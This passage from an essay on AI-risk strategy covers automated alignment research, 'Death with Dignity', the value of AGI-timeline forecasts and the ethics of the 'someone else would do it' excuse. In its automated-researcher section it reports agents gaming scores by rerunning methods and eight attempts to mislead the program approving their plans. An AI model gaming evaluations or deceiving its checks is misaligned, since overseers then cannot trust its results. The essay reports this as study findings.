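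Others might soon have discovered the same technique, which would reduce both the harm and the benefit. The most defensible projects are those whose safety benefits would otherwise come late but whose commercial benefits would come soon anyway, or don't exist. A test that detects deception in a model is easier to defend than a method that makes the model generally more helpful. Roon disliked the framing of capabilities against alignment and said that people who accept it "become mind killed". Mowshowitz's question about relative progress avoids that objection because it doesn't require classifying all research as one or the other.

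### When AI does the safety research

Machines may also be able to replace human safety researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to build automated alignment researchers. They gave these agents ten known failures to reduce in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored).

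For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks. The score was how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the method closed, averaged so that a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

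The agents improved the models on all ten failures. Models trained with the agents' leading methods also outperformed the untrained model on ten additional benchmarks the agents had never seen, one for each failure. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting agents with a human idea didn't help them. Running the model cost about $4 an hour per agent, against $150 an hour for a human. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips they trained on, while one human working for eight hours costs $1,200.

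Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test their ideas and try again. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it benefited from luck. In a fairer contest, the humans would have had the same chips and 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the program that approved its plans.

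The most important limit is that the failures were, in the words of the paper's title, "well-characterized", so good tests for them already existed. There is no benchmark for a failure that no one has noticed, and a dangerous failure might appear only after an AI has worked by itself for days. Chen and colleagues say their results may not generalise to open-ended research that people find hard to check.

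Within those limits, the study is a reason not to plan on spending years tuning fixes for familiar failures, since a system costing $4 an hour may soon do that job better. Such a system would make other human work more valuable. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. If agents can quickly fix whatever a test measures, the value of their fixes depends heavily on whether someone has written the right test.

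AI companies hope to hand over far more than this. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wants to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it. Human researchers' work would still matter under this plan, because whether AI solves alignment depends partly on whether people can tell good automated research from bad, and they have to learn how before they hand over the work. Researchers who overlook this could be tempted by a new version of the Idle Argument, that their work is unnecessary if AI is going to solve alignment and won't be enough if it isn't.

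### If catastrophe is overdetermined

Some people who are much more worried than Roon reach a similar conclusion, because they think so many things could go wrong that preventing any one of them won't save us. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came close to this view in a post of 1 April 2022 known as "Death with Dignity". He wrote that survival was unattainable. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world about a year later. The title was an April Fool's joke, but most of the post was serious.

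He didn't conclude that people should stop. He thought they needed a goal they could make progress towards even when survival looked hopeless, and proposed helping humanity "die with dignity". He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. If $p$ is the chance of survival, the log odds in bits are

$$\log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At a 1 per cent chance of survival the odds are 1 to 99, and at 2 per cent they are 1 to 49. Moving from one to the other adds

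$$\log_2 \frac{99}{49} \approx 1.01 \text{ bits}.$$

Seven projects that each added one bit, doubling the odds of survival, would raise the chance of survival from 1 per cent to about 56 per cent. Yudkowsky acknowledged that enough bits would mean survival, but advised people not to get their hopes up.

The scale is useful when a catastrophe has several sufficient causes. Suppose that three unsolved problems each have an independent 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. Humanity's chance of survival is then 0.1 per cent. Solving one problem raises it to 1 per cent, and solving a second raises it to 10 per cent. Solving the first cuts the risk of catastrophe only from 99.9 per cent to 99 per cent, but it adds 3.3 bits in log odds, nearly as much as solving the second. That work matters a great deal if others solve the remaining problems, but very little otherwise. If catastrophe were certain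 whatever anyone did, no project would add any bits.

Log odds are less useful for deciding where effort does the most good. One bit raises a 1 per cent chance of survival by about one percentage point, but it raises a 50 per cent chance by about 17 points, which saves about 17 times as many lives on average. Yudkowsky took this into account, saying he had worked hardest when survival seemed closer to an even chance and had burned himself out to some degree as a result.

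He also warned against reasoning that, because everyone will die if a plan fails, one may as well assume it will work. This is partly right, because worlds where every plan fails can't affect the choice between plans, but it ignores worlds where a different plan would have succeeded. Yudkowsky added that people rarely make only one such assumption. Someone who relies on three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, is preparing for a world with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real.

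### Replies to "Death with Dignity"

Many readers hated the slogan. One commenter said that, whatever the best course of action was, the slogan amounted to giving up. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but wanted a different attitude towards it. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an out is a card that would let a losing player win. A good player who is far behind works out which cards could save her and plays so that she can use them if they come. Ladish found the idea of playing to your outs more motivating than "die with dignity", which people usually associate with terminally ill patients ending their lives. He had recently spoken to a leading alignment researcher who had lost motivation because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail.

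Commenters replied that Magic players know which cards are in their deck, whereas nobody knows all of humanity's outs. A person who believes she has found the only out may take reckless risks for it and ruin others she hasn't noticed. It is also easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves alignment, so a few such people would outweigh many sensible ones. Ladish thought the shortage of people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem than people making dangerous ones. He admitted that he knew of no outs himself and was working on things that an out might require.

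Another commenter defended Yudkowsky's wording as practical. When every plan seems to leave no chance of survival, people may still be able to tell which plan is more dignified and choose it. This works only if the plans that seem more dignified are also the ones that help more, and people who feel noble about a plan may be poor judges of it.

Another, simpler reply is that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic. One of his colleagues noted in the comments that most people working full time on alignment put the chance of catastrophe far lower. If the risk is 20 per cent, the value of reducing it is clear without a special unit.

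Later events also count against his prediction that, in the end, nobody would listen to the people who understood the danger. In 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research. The following year Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, an autumn 2026 post by Mowshowitz, credits the book with persuading Representative Greg Casar that AI could cause human extinction. The post also quotes Soares on a meeting he had planned with one representative in Washington. At least six turned up and asked how much time was left and what they should do.

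## Is a forecast useful to someone who cannot change the date?

People who can't change the date of AGI may still need a forecast of it to decide what to do, and would need it far more than someone who could choose the date. A fruit grower can't stop a frost, for example, but she can cover her trees if she hears that one is coming.

Still, many forecasts are useless. A grower who has no covers, or who covers her trees every night anyway, gains nothing from a frost warning.

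### What a forecast is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after learning something rather than before. Suppose a researcher has to choose between two projects whose results depend on when AGI arrives.

| | AGI within three years | AGI later |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick project** | 6 | 3 |
| **Slow project** | 0 | 10 |

Let $p$ be the chance that AGI arrives within three years. The quick project is worth $6p + 3(1-p) = 3 + 3p$ on average, and the slow one is worth $10(1-p)$. The quick project is better when

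$$3 + 3p > 10 - 10p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{7}{13} \approx 54\%.$$

At 50 per cent, the quick project is worth 4.5 and the slow one 5, so she picks the slow one. If she could find out in advance whether AGI was coming within three years, she would do the quick project if it was and get 6, or the slow project if it wasn't and get 10. Her average would be 8 instead of 5, so the information is worth 3 to her.

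Real forecasts are never that good. Suppose a new report will move her estimate to either 30 or 70 per cent, with equal chances. At 30 per cent she does the slow project, worth 7, and at 70 per cent she does the quick one, worth 5.1. The average is 6.05, so the report is worth about 1. A weaker report that would move her estimate to 47 or 53 per cent is worth nothing, because she would choose the slow project either way. A forecast that rises from 20 to 30 per cent doesn't help her either. She can expect to achieve 7 instead of 8, which may upset her, but she should carry on with the same work.

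In general, if $u_a$ is the value of option $a$ and $s$ is what she might learn, the value of information is

$$E_s\Big[\max_a E(u_a \mid s)\Big] - \max_a E(u_a).$$

It is zero if the same option comes out best whatever she learns.

She might also put off choosing until she knows more. If she would know the answer after a year, but each project would have lost 30 per cent of its value by then, waiting would be worth $0.7 \times 8 = 5.6$, slightly more than choosing now. If her probability would only move to 30 or 70 per cent after the year, waiting would be worth about 4.2, and she should start at once. AGI is more like the second case. When a reader asked whether a year of new data should reduce the uncertainty about when AI will automate coding, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily increase, especially if the date seemed to be moving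 further away.

### When the date makes no difference

John Wentworth argued in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022) that the date of AGI mostly doesn't affect what alignment researchers should do. He estimated that implementing, testing and deploying the best existing idea would take about 18 months. If AGI is further away than that, researchers should look for better ideas, whether it is ten years away or a hundred. He put the cutoff for recruitment and training at about five years, because a brilliant student may need three to five years of study before making progress. Most changes in a forecast don't cross either cutoff.

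One commenter objected that the date is also evidence about what kind of AI to expect. If AGI is less than ten years away, the first dangerous models will probably resemble existing ones, so studying how existing models work internally should be useful. If AGI is thirty years away, they might work quite differently. Wentworth replied that researchers should ask directly which design will reach AGI first. That question is more useful when they can answer it, but a date can still help them. Another commenter pointed out that if humanity lost the ability to make chips, AGI would take longer, leaving more time for someone to invent a different design.

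Wentworth's rule was more comforting in 2022, when he could say that most forecasters were very confident AGI was more than 18 months away. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If that forecast is roughly right, alignment researchers are close to Wentworth's first threshold and, by his own argument, should care about the date.

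*Clarifying the kind of timelines work I think is low-importance*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more narrowly that it was useful to learn that AGI had at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, but much less useful to learn whether the chance was one in three or two in three. It matters even less, on this view, whether the chance by 2030 is 15 per cent or 30. This is reasonable for someone deciding whether to work on AI risk at all, but less convincing for someone choosing between projects. If the slow project in the table were worth 4.5 instead of 10, the threshold would fall from 54 per cent to 20, and the difference between 15 and 30 would determine which project to choose.

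In 2025 the leader of PauseAI US went further than Wentworth and argued that people had known for at least two years that a catastrophe was too likely and too close. On this view, anyone who changes strategy whenever a new model comes out has picked too fragile a strategy, and should find one that works whatever the date, such as campaigning for a pause. This is like adding a third project to the table, worth 7 if AGI came early and 11 if it came late. The researcher would always choose it and could stop reading forecasts. But few people have such an option. Even people campaigning for a pause have to decide whether to organise protests this month or spend six years helping sympathetic candidates rise from local office.

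The same post complains that people abandon projects that would peak in 2029 and lose months looking for faster, worse ones. They act as if work counts only if it is finished before the median date. This ignores both the chance that AGI comes later and the good a project does before it is complete. If the slow project were worth 2 instead of 0 when AGI came early, the quick one would be better only if the chance of early AGI were above 64 per cent.

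Critics of the post replied that most of the people who will make the important decisions don't yet believe that powerful AI is near, and that well-supported forecasts have persuaded some of them, including some in government. So a campaigner may be able to use a forecast to influence a minister, even if it makes no difference to her own plans.

The minister probably needs a different kind of forecast, however. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* argues that conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if someone takes a particular step, help more with policy than ordinary ones. A legislator considering a waiting period for new models wants to know how much later AGI would arrive with the rule than without it. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute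 tested them about a year earlier.

### How far the forecasts disagree

Forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things. In July 2026, the two main AGI questions on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, had about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey that 1,580 AI researchers answered in December 2024, run by the research group AI Impacts. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on the risks of human extinction, gives his own forecast in *Broad Timelines* (2026).

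| Forecaster | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, a language puzzle test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
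| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and harder exams, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Ord | AI could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
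| AI Impacts | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |

Single years in the table are medians, except the first. The AI Futures forecasts are based on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. So the experts gave AGI by 2050 only about a 40 per cent chance. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047 on the same condition.

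Definitions explain a lot of this. The AI Impacts researchers put the automation of every occupation 56 years after machines that do every task better and more cheaply, though it's hard to see what would be left to automate. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey aren't sure why the gap is so large either. But definitions can't explain why one group thinks AI may well be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 while another expects something similar around 2050. These groups disagree about how fast AI is improving.

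There are reasons to discount both forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts answered before the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast came out, and similar forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to expect AGI earlier than 2050, though being right about 18 months of progress doesn't prove that anyone can date AGI.

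The AI Futures Project has revised its estimates several times this year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the project's best-known scenario (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They later raised this to about 75 per cent. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly and said they felt somewhat more confident (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

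Less than three months later they shortened their timelines again, by much more. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent. They haven't settled why the model was wrong. They were right to respond to the evidence, but a forecast that moves this far in three months could move back. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

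This disagreement matters a lot to the researcher choosing between two projects. Say she reads the AI Futures Project's view as an 80 per cent chance of AGI within three years and the Forecasting Research Institute's as 5 per cent. If she trusts them equally, her own figure is 42.5 per cent and she should do the slow project. If she gives the AI Futures Project two-thirds of the weight, her figure is 55 per cent and she should do the quick one. She therefore has good reason to spend a few days working out whom to believe. If the two groups had said 5 and 30 per cent, she would have no such reason, because she should do the slow project however she weighted them.

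### Planning for early and late dates

Ord thinks it's a mistake to side with either group. His forecast has an 80 per cent range from three years to a hundred, and he thinks everyone's should be broad because so many well-informed people disagree. Even people known for predicting a particular date are less certain than their reputations suggest. In March 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top experts at nearly every cognitive task implied a 28 per cent chance during the current presidential term, 35 per cent during the next, 13 per cent during the one after and 24 per cent later. Under that forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65 per cent chance of planning for the wrong one.

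People can't respond to that much uncertainty by choosing whichever date suits them. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord imagines a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten or more. The mayor can't just assume the later date, because the town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, in case there is time to finish them.

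Some people think that those working on AI risk should focus on early dates even if late ones are just as likely. Fewer people are ready for an early AGI, so each can do more. An early AGI may also be riskier, and it's easier to make concrete plans for a world that still looks like today's. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* adds that work aimed at early dates usually stays useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less often useful if AGI comes early.

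Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions this. It defines "leverage" as the impact a strategy would have if a particular scenario came true, and compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. With more time, people concerned about the risk can raise more money, train more researchers and understand the problem better. Preventing an AI takeover also does more good if the future that follows is better. In Forethought's two estimates, that future is 30 to 50 per cent more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a sudden change in 2027 would be more likely to leave a few people with extreme power. Its value falls again in the 2045 scenario, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence.

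Suppose someone gives the 2027 scenario a 30 per cent chance and the 2035 scenario 40 per cent, and values the future at 1 in the first and 1.3 in the second. An experienced researcher might be able to cut the risk of takeover by 2 percentage points if AGI came early but only 1 if it came later. Her expected impact is

$$0.3 \times 2 \times 1 = 0.6 \quad \text{against} \quad 0.4 \times 1 \times 1.3 = 0.52,$$

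so she should concentrate on 2027 although she thinks it less likely. A donor who needs time to find good projects might manage 1 point if AGI came early and 1.5 if it came later. He gets 0.3 against 0.78 and should concentrate on 2035. Forethought reaches the same split between researchers and donors, and suggests that people trying to improve the future in other ways should plan for dates more than ten years off. Its estimates of the future's value are very rough, and it concedes that making them on another day could have put the 2027 scenario first.

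A group can prepare for several dates even if each member prepares for only one. In the example of the two projects at 50 per cent, if a second person on the same project adds only half as much as the first, two researchers who both choose the slow project achieve $5 + 2.5 = 7.5$ on average. If they take one project each, they achieve $5 + 4.5 = 9.5$, even though one of them is doing the project that looked worse. Ord recommends this kind of specialisation. He thinks governments give far too little attention to early dates, while people who already work on AI risk may give too little to late ones. Some of his readers disagree about the second group, because much of its research on problems other than alignment would take too long to be useful if AGI came soon.

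Mowshowitz wants people to be ready for either an early or a late date, and he rejects any plan that would fail in one of the two cases. That test is sensible for a government's whole programme but too strict for one person's work, because it would rule out both the evacuation plan and the earthworks.

### Study, savings and career

Short timelines reduce the value of long projects less than people expect. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have any real influence, including planning, writing and publication. He gives transformative AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by then, so the book keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. More generally, if there is a probability $p$ that AGI makes a long project worthless, the project is still better than a reliable short one if it would otherwise do more than $1/(1-p)$ times as much good. That threshold is 1.25 times as much good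 when $p$ is 20 per cent, twice as much at 50 per cent and five times as much at 80 per cent. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time. He also warns against avoiding long projects just because it would be embarrassing to be halfway through one when AGI arrived.

The same reasoning applies to getting a degree. Suppose a degree costs a student $100,000 in fees and lost wages, and would add $300,000 to her earnings over a normal career, in today's money. Even if AI might wipe out the whole advantage as soon as she graduates, the degree is worth it financially as long as she has more than a one-in-three chance of a normal career. A forecast moving from 2045 to 2038 is no reason to drop out, but she might if she were nearly certain that AI would take over her profession by 2029. AGI and unemployment also needn't arrive together.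 Ord thinks a superintelligent system might need anywhere from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job, because some experience takes time to acquire. A course she can pause, or one that gives her a useful qualification halfway through, is safer because she can decide again when she knows more.

Careers in AI safety and policy depend more on the date. Someone who already has the skills can do the most about an early AGI by starting work now, while a student who needs five more years of training is mostly preparing for a later one. Forethought gives examples of work that is useful mainly if AGI is still many years away, such as outreach to school pupils, backing candidates for junior political offices and building up AI safety research in China. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are most valuable if AGI arrives soon.

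Saving for retirement depends less on when AGI arrives than on what it does. If it killed everyone, or made everything almost free, the savings would be wasted. If it replaced most workers but left property rights alone, people would need their savings more than ever. Suppose a saver gives the first kind of outcome a 15 per cent chance and the second 15 per cent, and thinks that money would be worth twice as much to her in the second. A dollar saved is then worth

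$$0.15 \times 0 + 0.15 \times 2 + 0.7 \times 1 = 1,$$

exactly what it would be worth without AGI. What she invests in is more sensitive to the date. Forethought notes that shares in the leading AI companies are a better bet if AGI comes soon, because over a longer period there is more chance of a crash or of newer companies overtaking them.

Some choices are sound across the whole range of dates. Savings that would cover several months without work are useful whether she loses her job to AI in 2028 or to an ordinary recession in 2040. So are skills that several kinds of employer would pay for. Borrowing heavily in the hope that AGI will arrive before the repayments fall due is a bad idea for almost anyone, because it works only if the borrower is right about both the date and what happens to debts afterwards.

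## Does it excuse a researcher that someone else would do the work?

In a post that Mowshowitz records, Simeon told Roon that a few people at the forefront of AI were irreplaceable and would "have blood on their hands" if AGI came too fast and ended in disaster. He seems to have thought they would be to blame because they were irreplaceable. But nearly every AI researcher is probably replaceable, and some take comfort in that, saying that someone else would do the work if they didn't.

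We can write out this replacement excuse as an argument:

1. If I refuse to do this work, someone else will do it.
2. So the outcome will be no better if I refuse.
3. An act is wrong only if some alternative would have had a better outcome.
4. So it isn't wrong for me to do the work.

To philosophers, someone with an excuse did wrong but isn't to blame, perhaps because she acted under threat, while someone with a justification did nothing wrong. Despite its name, the replacement excuse is an attempted justification. Only researchers who think it would be better if nobody did their work need it. Roon thinks the risk is low and expects great benefits, so he can defend his job without arguing that someone else would do it.

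### The weapons scientist

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that his country shouldn't be doing this research, but says, truthfully, that someone else would take the job if he turned it down. Glover pointed out that this argument would also seem to excuse hired killers and people who torture prisoners for the police, since there will always be somebody else willing to do that work.

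Most people wouldn't accept this excuse from a torturer, but consequentialists find it hard to say what is wrong with it if the results are the same either way. Kagan answers that even a small chance of making a difference matters when the difference would be large. That doesn't help if the researcher is sure that someone else would do the work.

Bernard Williams (1973) described a harder case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George, a chemist in poor health, can't find work, so his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal.

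If George takes the job, the weapons will therefore probably develop more slowly, which is a stronger argument for accepting than that his refusal would make no difference. A consequentialist who considers only the effect on the laboratory's work should tell him to accept.

### What else George could do

The consequentialist defence depends on four quantities, and people who use it usually mention only two of them. Let $H$ be the harm George would do in the job and $H'$ the harm the keener chemist would do. Let $G$ be the good George would do if he refused and worked elsewhere, and $G'$ the good the other man would do elsewhere if George took the job. Accepting leads to $G' - H$ and refusing leads to $G - H'$, so accepting is better when

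$$H' - H > G - G'.$$

Suppose the keen chemist would do 100 units of harm in the job and George only 80. Suppose also that George could do 30 units of good as a teacher and the keen chemist only 5. If George takes the job, he prevents 20 units of harm, but 25 units of good are lost. He should therefore refuse, even though his replacement would do more harm in the job than he would.

If the replacement would do exactly as much harm in the job as George, then George should refuse it if he would do even slightly more good elsewhere than the other man would. Glover thought this was likely in practice. A scientist who worries about what his research is for can look for a more useful project, while the other applicants may not be choosing their work for its usefulness.

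"Someone else will do it" is also rarely certain. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the laboratory couldn't fill the post, the expected harm from refusing would fall from 100 to 90, and George's advantage over his replacement would halve.

The defence is weaker for most AI researchers than for George. His reluctance makes him a worse weapons chemist than the man he keeps out. But an AI company generally hires the best applicant, so the person it chooses will probably advance the work faster than the runner-up would have. Someone who works slowly to reduce harm has to hide that. Glover imagined a scientist who does just enough to avoid dismissal, and doubted that such a person could lie about his work every day without becoming dishonest in the rest of his life.

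AI researchers who worry about catastrophe often have good alternatives. A skilled engineer who could work on AI control, where few people work, gives up a lot of good by staying in pretraining. But if she would be mediocre at safety research, or can't get a job in it, she gives up less.

### Side effects and clean hands

Glover's scientist would also influence other people. If he accepts the job, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research. If another applicant gets it, those turned down will probably complain about the job market and do nothing to discredit the field. A scientist who refuses on principle may discredit it a little, and he can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover wrote that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

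He used the term "spirals" for cases where the number of people doing something affects how many others do it. Irving describes one when he claims that each researcher who stops makes it easier for the next to stop. Williams doubted that George's refusal would have this effect, because he thought George wasn't a public enough figure to set a precedent and other chemists had probably already made up their minds. Whether a refusal influences anyone seems to depend on who refuses and who hears of it.

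Glover accepted that side effects won't always be enough to justify refusing. If the scientist is obscure, with a large family and no other offers, a strict consequentialist would have to tell him to take the job.

Some people would say the researcher should still refuse, because he shouldn't be the one who does it. Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that an honest person can let lies come into the world, but not through him. Glover thought the principle could make people too concerned with their own virtue. Someone who refuses in order to avoid doing wrong himself may leave others worse off, so we may admire his character and still think he made the wrong choice.

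In Williams's other famous example, Jim, a visitor to a South American town, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. On the consequentialist view, Jim would then be responsible for what Pedro does, because he could have prevented it. Williams called this negative responsibility.

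Williams thought it left out that Pedro has intentions of his own, and that Jim's refusal doesn't make Pedro shoot. If the captain told Jim that his refusal left no alternative, Williams wrote, "he would have been lying, like most who use that phrase". The same goes for an AI company that claims its rivals leave it no choice, because they affect the consequences of each option but the company still chooses between them.

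Williams also objected that consequentialism makes what George must do depend on other people's plans. Opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments that give his life meaning, yet a consequentialist would have him set it aside merely because a more eager man wants the job. Williams doubted that this could be right, although he thought Jim probably should accept the captain's offer.

Jim saves nineteen identifiable people, immediately and almost certainly, while George slows some research by an unknown amount over a career, if he can keep it up. A researcher who says she must build AGI because her replacement would be worse is usually much closer to George's position than to Jim's.

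### Parfit on harm that people do together

Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that step 3 of the excuse is false. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. The man would still have died if either gunman hadn't fired, so step 3 implies that neither did anything wrong, which is absurd.

Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong even if it makes nothing worse, because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. This view needs a rule for whose acts belong to the set, or we could include those of innocent people. Parfit included only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. In the shooting, that group is the two gunmen. It excludes a passer-by, because the man would have lived if the gunmen alone had held their fire.

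Suppose five companies each build an AGI that would be enough on its own to cause a catastrophe. All five together are the smallest group that could have prevented it. Each company that knew the danger therefore acted wrongly, and none can defend itself by pointing to the other four.

George's case is slightly different because only one of the two chemists will do the work, which makes the excuse look worse. A murderer can't defend himself by proving that someone else was waiting to kill the same victim. The second man hasn't killed anybody, so the murderer can't even share the guilt with him. He would have a better defence if the second man had been planning to kill twenty people, which would make his case resemble Jim's.

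Parfit still thought it mattered whether someone was replaceable. In another of his examples, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform to raise a lift. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is available to stand there instead, and only you could save ten other people elsewhere. If you counted an equal share of the hundred as yours, you would stay, because 25 lives is more than ten. Parfit thought you should let the fifth person take your place, since the miners would be saved either way and the ten would die if you stayed.

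A researcher choosing between two good jobs should ask where she is harder to replace. It doesn't follow that a harmful job is acceptable because she is easy to replace.

### Kutz on complicity

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference their own part makes. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. More than a thousand Allied aircraft took part, and the firestorm was already burning before many of the crews dropped their bombs, so no single crew could have saved the city by staying home. Kutz still holds the crewmen accountable for the raid because each of them meant to help carry it out.

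This fits a researcher inside an AI company well. She may do a thousandth of the work on a model, but she does it to help build the model. If releasing the model is reckless, she can't attribute the recklessness entirely to other people.

It fits the relationship between companies less well. Bomber crews share a plan, while OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to beat each other, so an Anthropic employee doesn't intend to play a part in what OpenAI does. Parfit's test covers rivals more easily because it doesn't require a shared intention.

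Kutz's view may also cover too many people. A cook at an AI company knows that she is helping it operate, and a safety researcher knows that a safer model is easier to sell. Neither is in the same position as someone who designs the training run. Before blaming them as much as the designer, we would need to know how close their work is to the danger and what they were trying to achieve.

### A formula for degrees of responsibility

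Two computer scientists have tried to measure how responsibility varies. In their definition, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the idea that an act can cause an outcome even if the outcome doesn't depend on it as things stand. It is enough that the outcome would depend on the act if some other facts were different. If $k$ is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change, the degree of responsibility is

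$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

If a candidate wins 6–5, each of her voters could have changed the result alone, so $k = 0$ and each scores 1. If she wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so $k = 5$ and each scores $\tfrac{1}{6}$. Someone whose act wasn't a cause scores 0.

If five companies could each build AGI alone, four would have to drop out before the result depended on the fifth, so each scores $\tfrac{1}{5}$. Suppose one of them has 100 engineers and could manage with any 80. For AGI to depend on one particular engineer there, all four rivals would have to stop and 20 of her colleagues would have to leave. That is 24 changes, so she scores $\tfrac{1}{25}$.

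| Person or company | Other changes needed, $k$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Voter in a 6–5 win | 0 | 1 |
| Voter in an 11–0 win | 5 | 1/6 |
| One of five companies, each able to build AGI | 4 | 1/5 |
| Engineer, counting each rival as one decision | 24 | 1/25 |
| Engineer, counting the rivals' staff one by one | 104 | 1/105 |

The last row assumes that each rival also has 100 engineers and needs 80. Stopping one company would then take 21 departures, and stopping all four would take 84. The engineer's score falls by about three-quarters, although nothing about her has changed. Which of the two scores is right depends on whether a chief executive could stop a whole company with one decision.

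The scores don't add up to a fixed total, so nobody can use the formula to argue that a limited amount of responsibility is divided among the people involved. The hundred engineers' scores of $\tfrac{1}{25}$ each add up to 4, and the six voters' scores in the close election add up to 6.

### Should responsibility shrink as more people join in?

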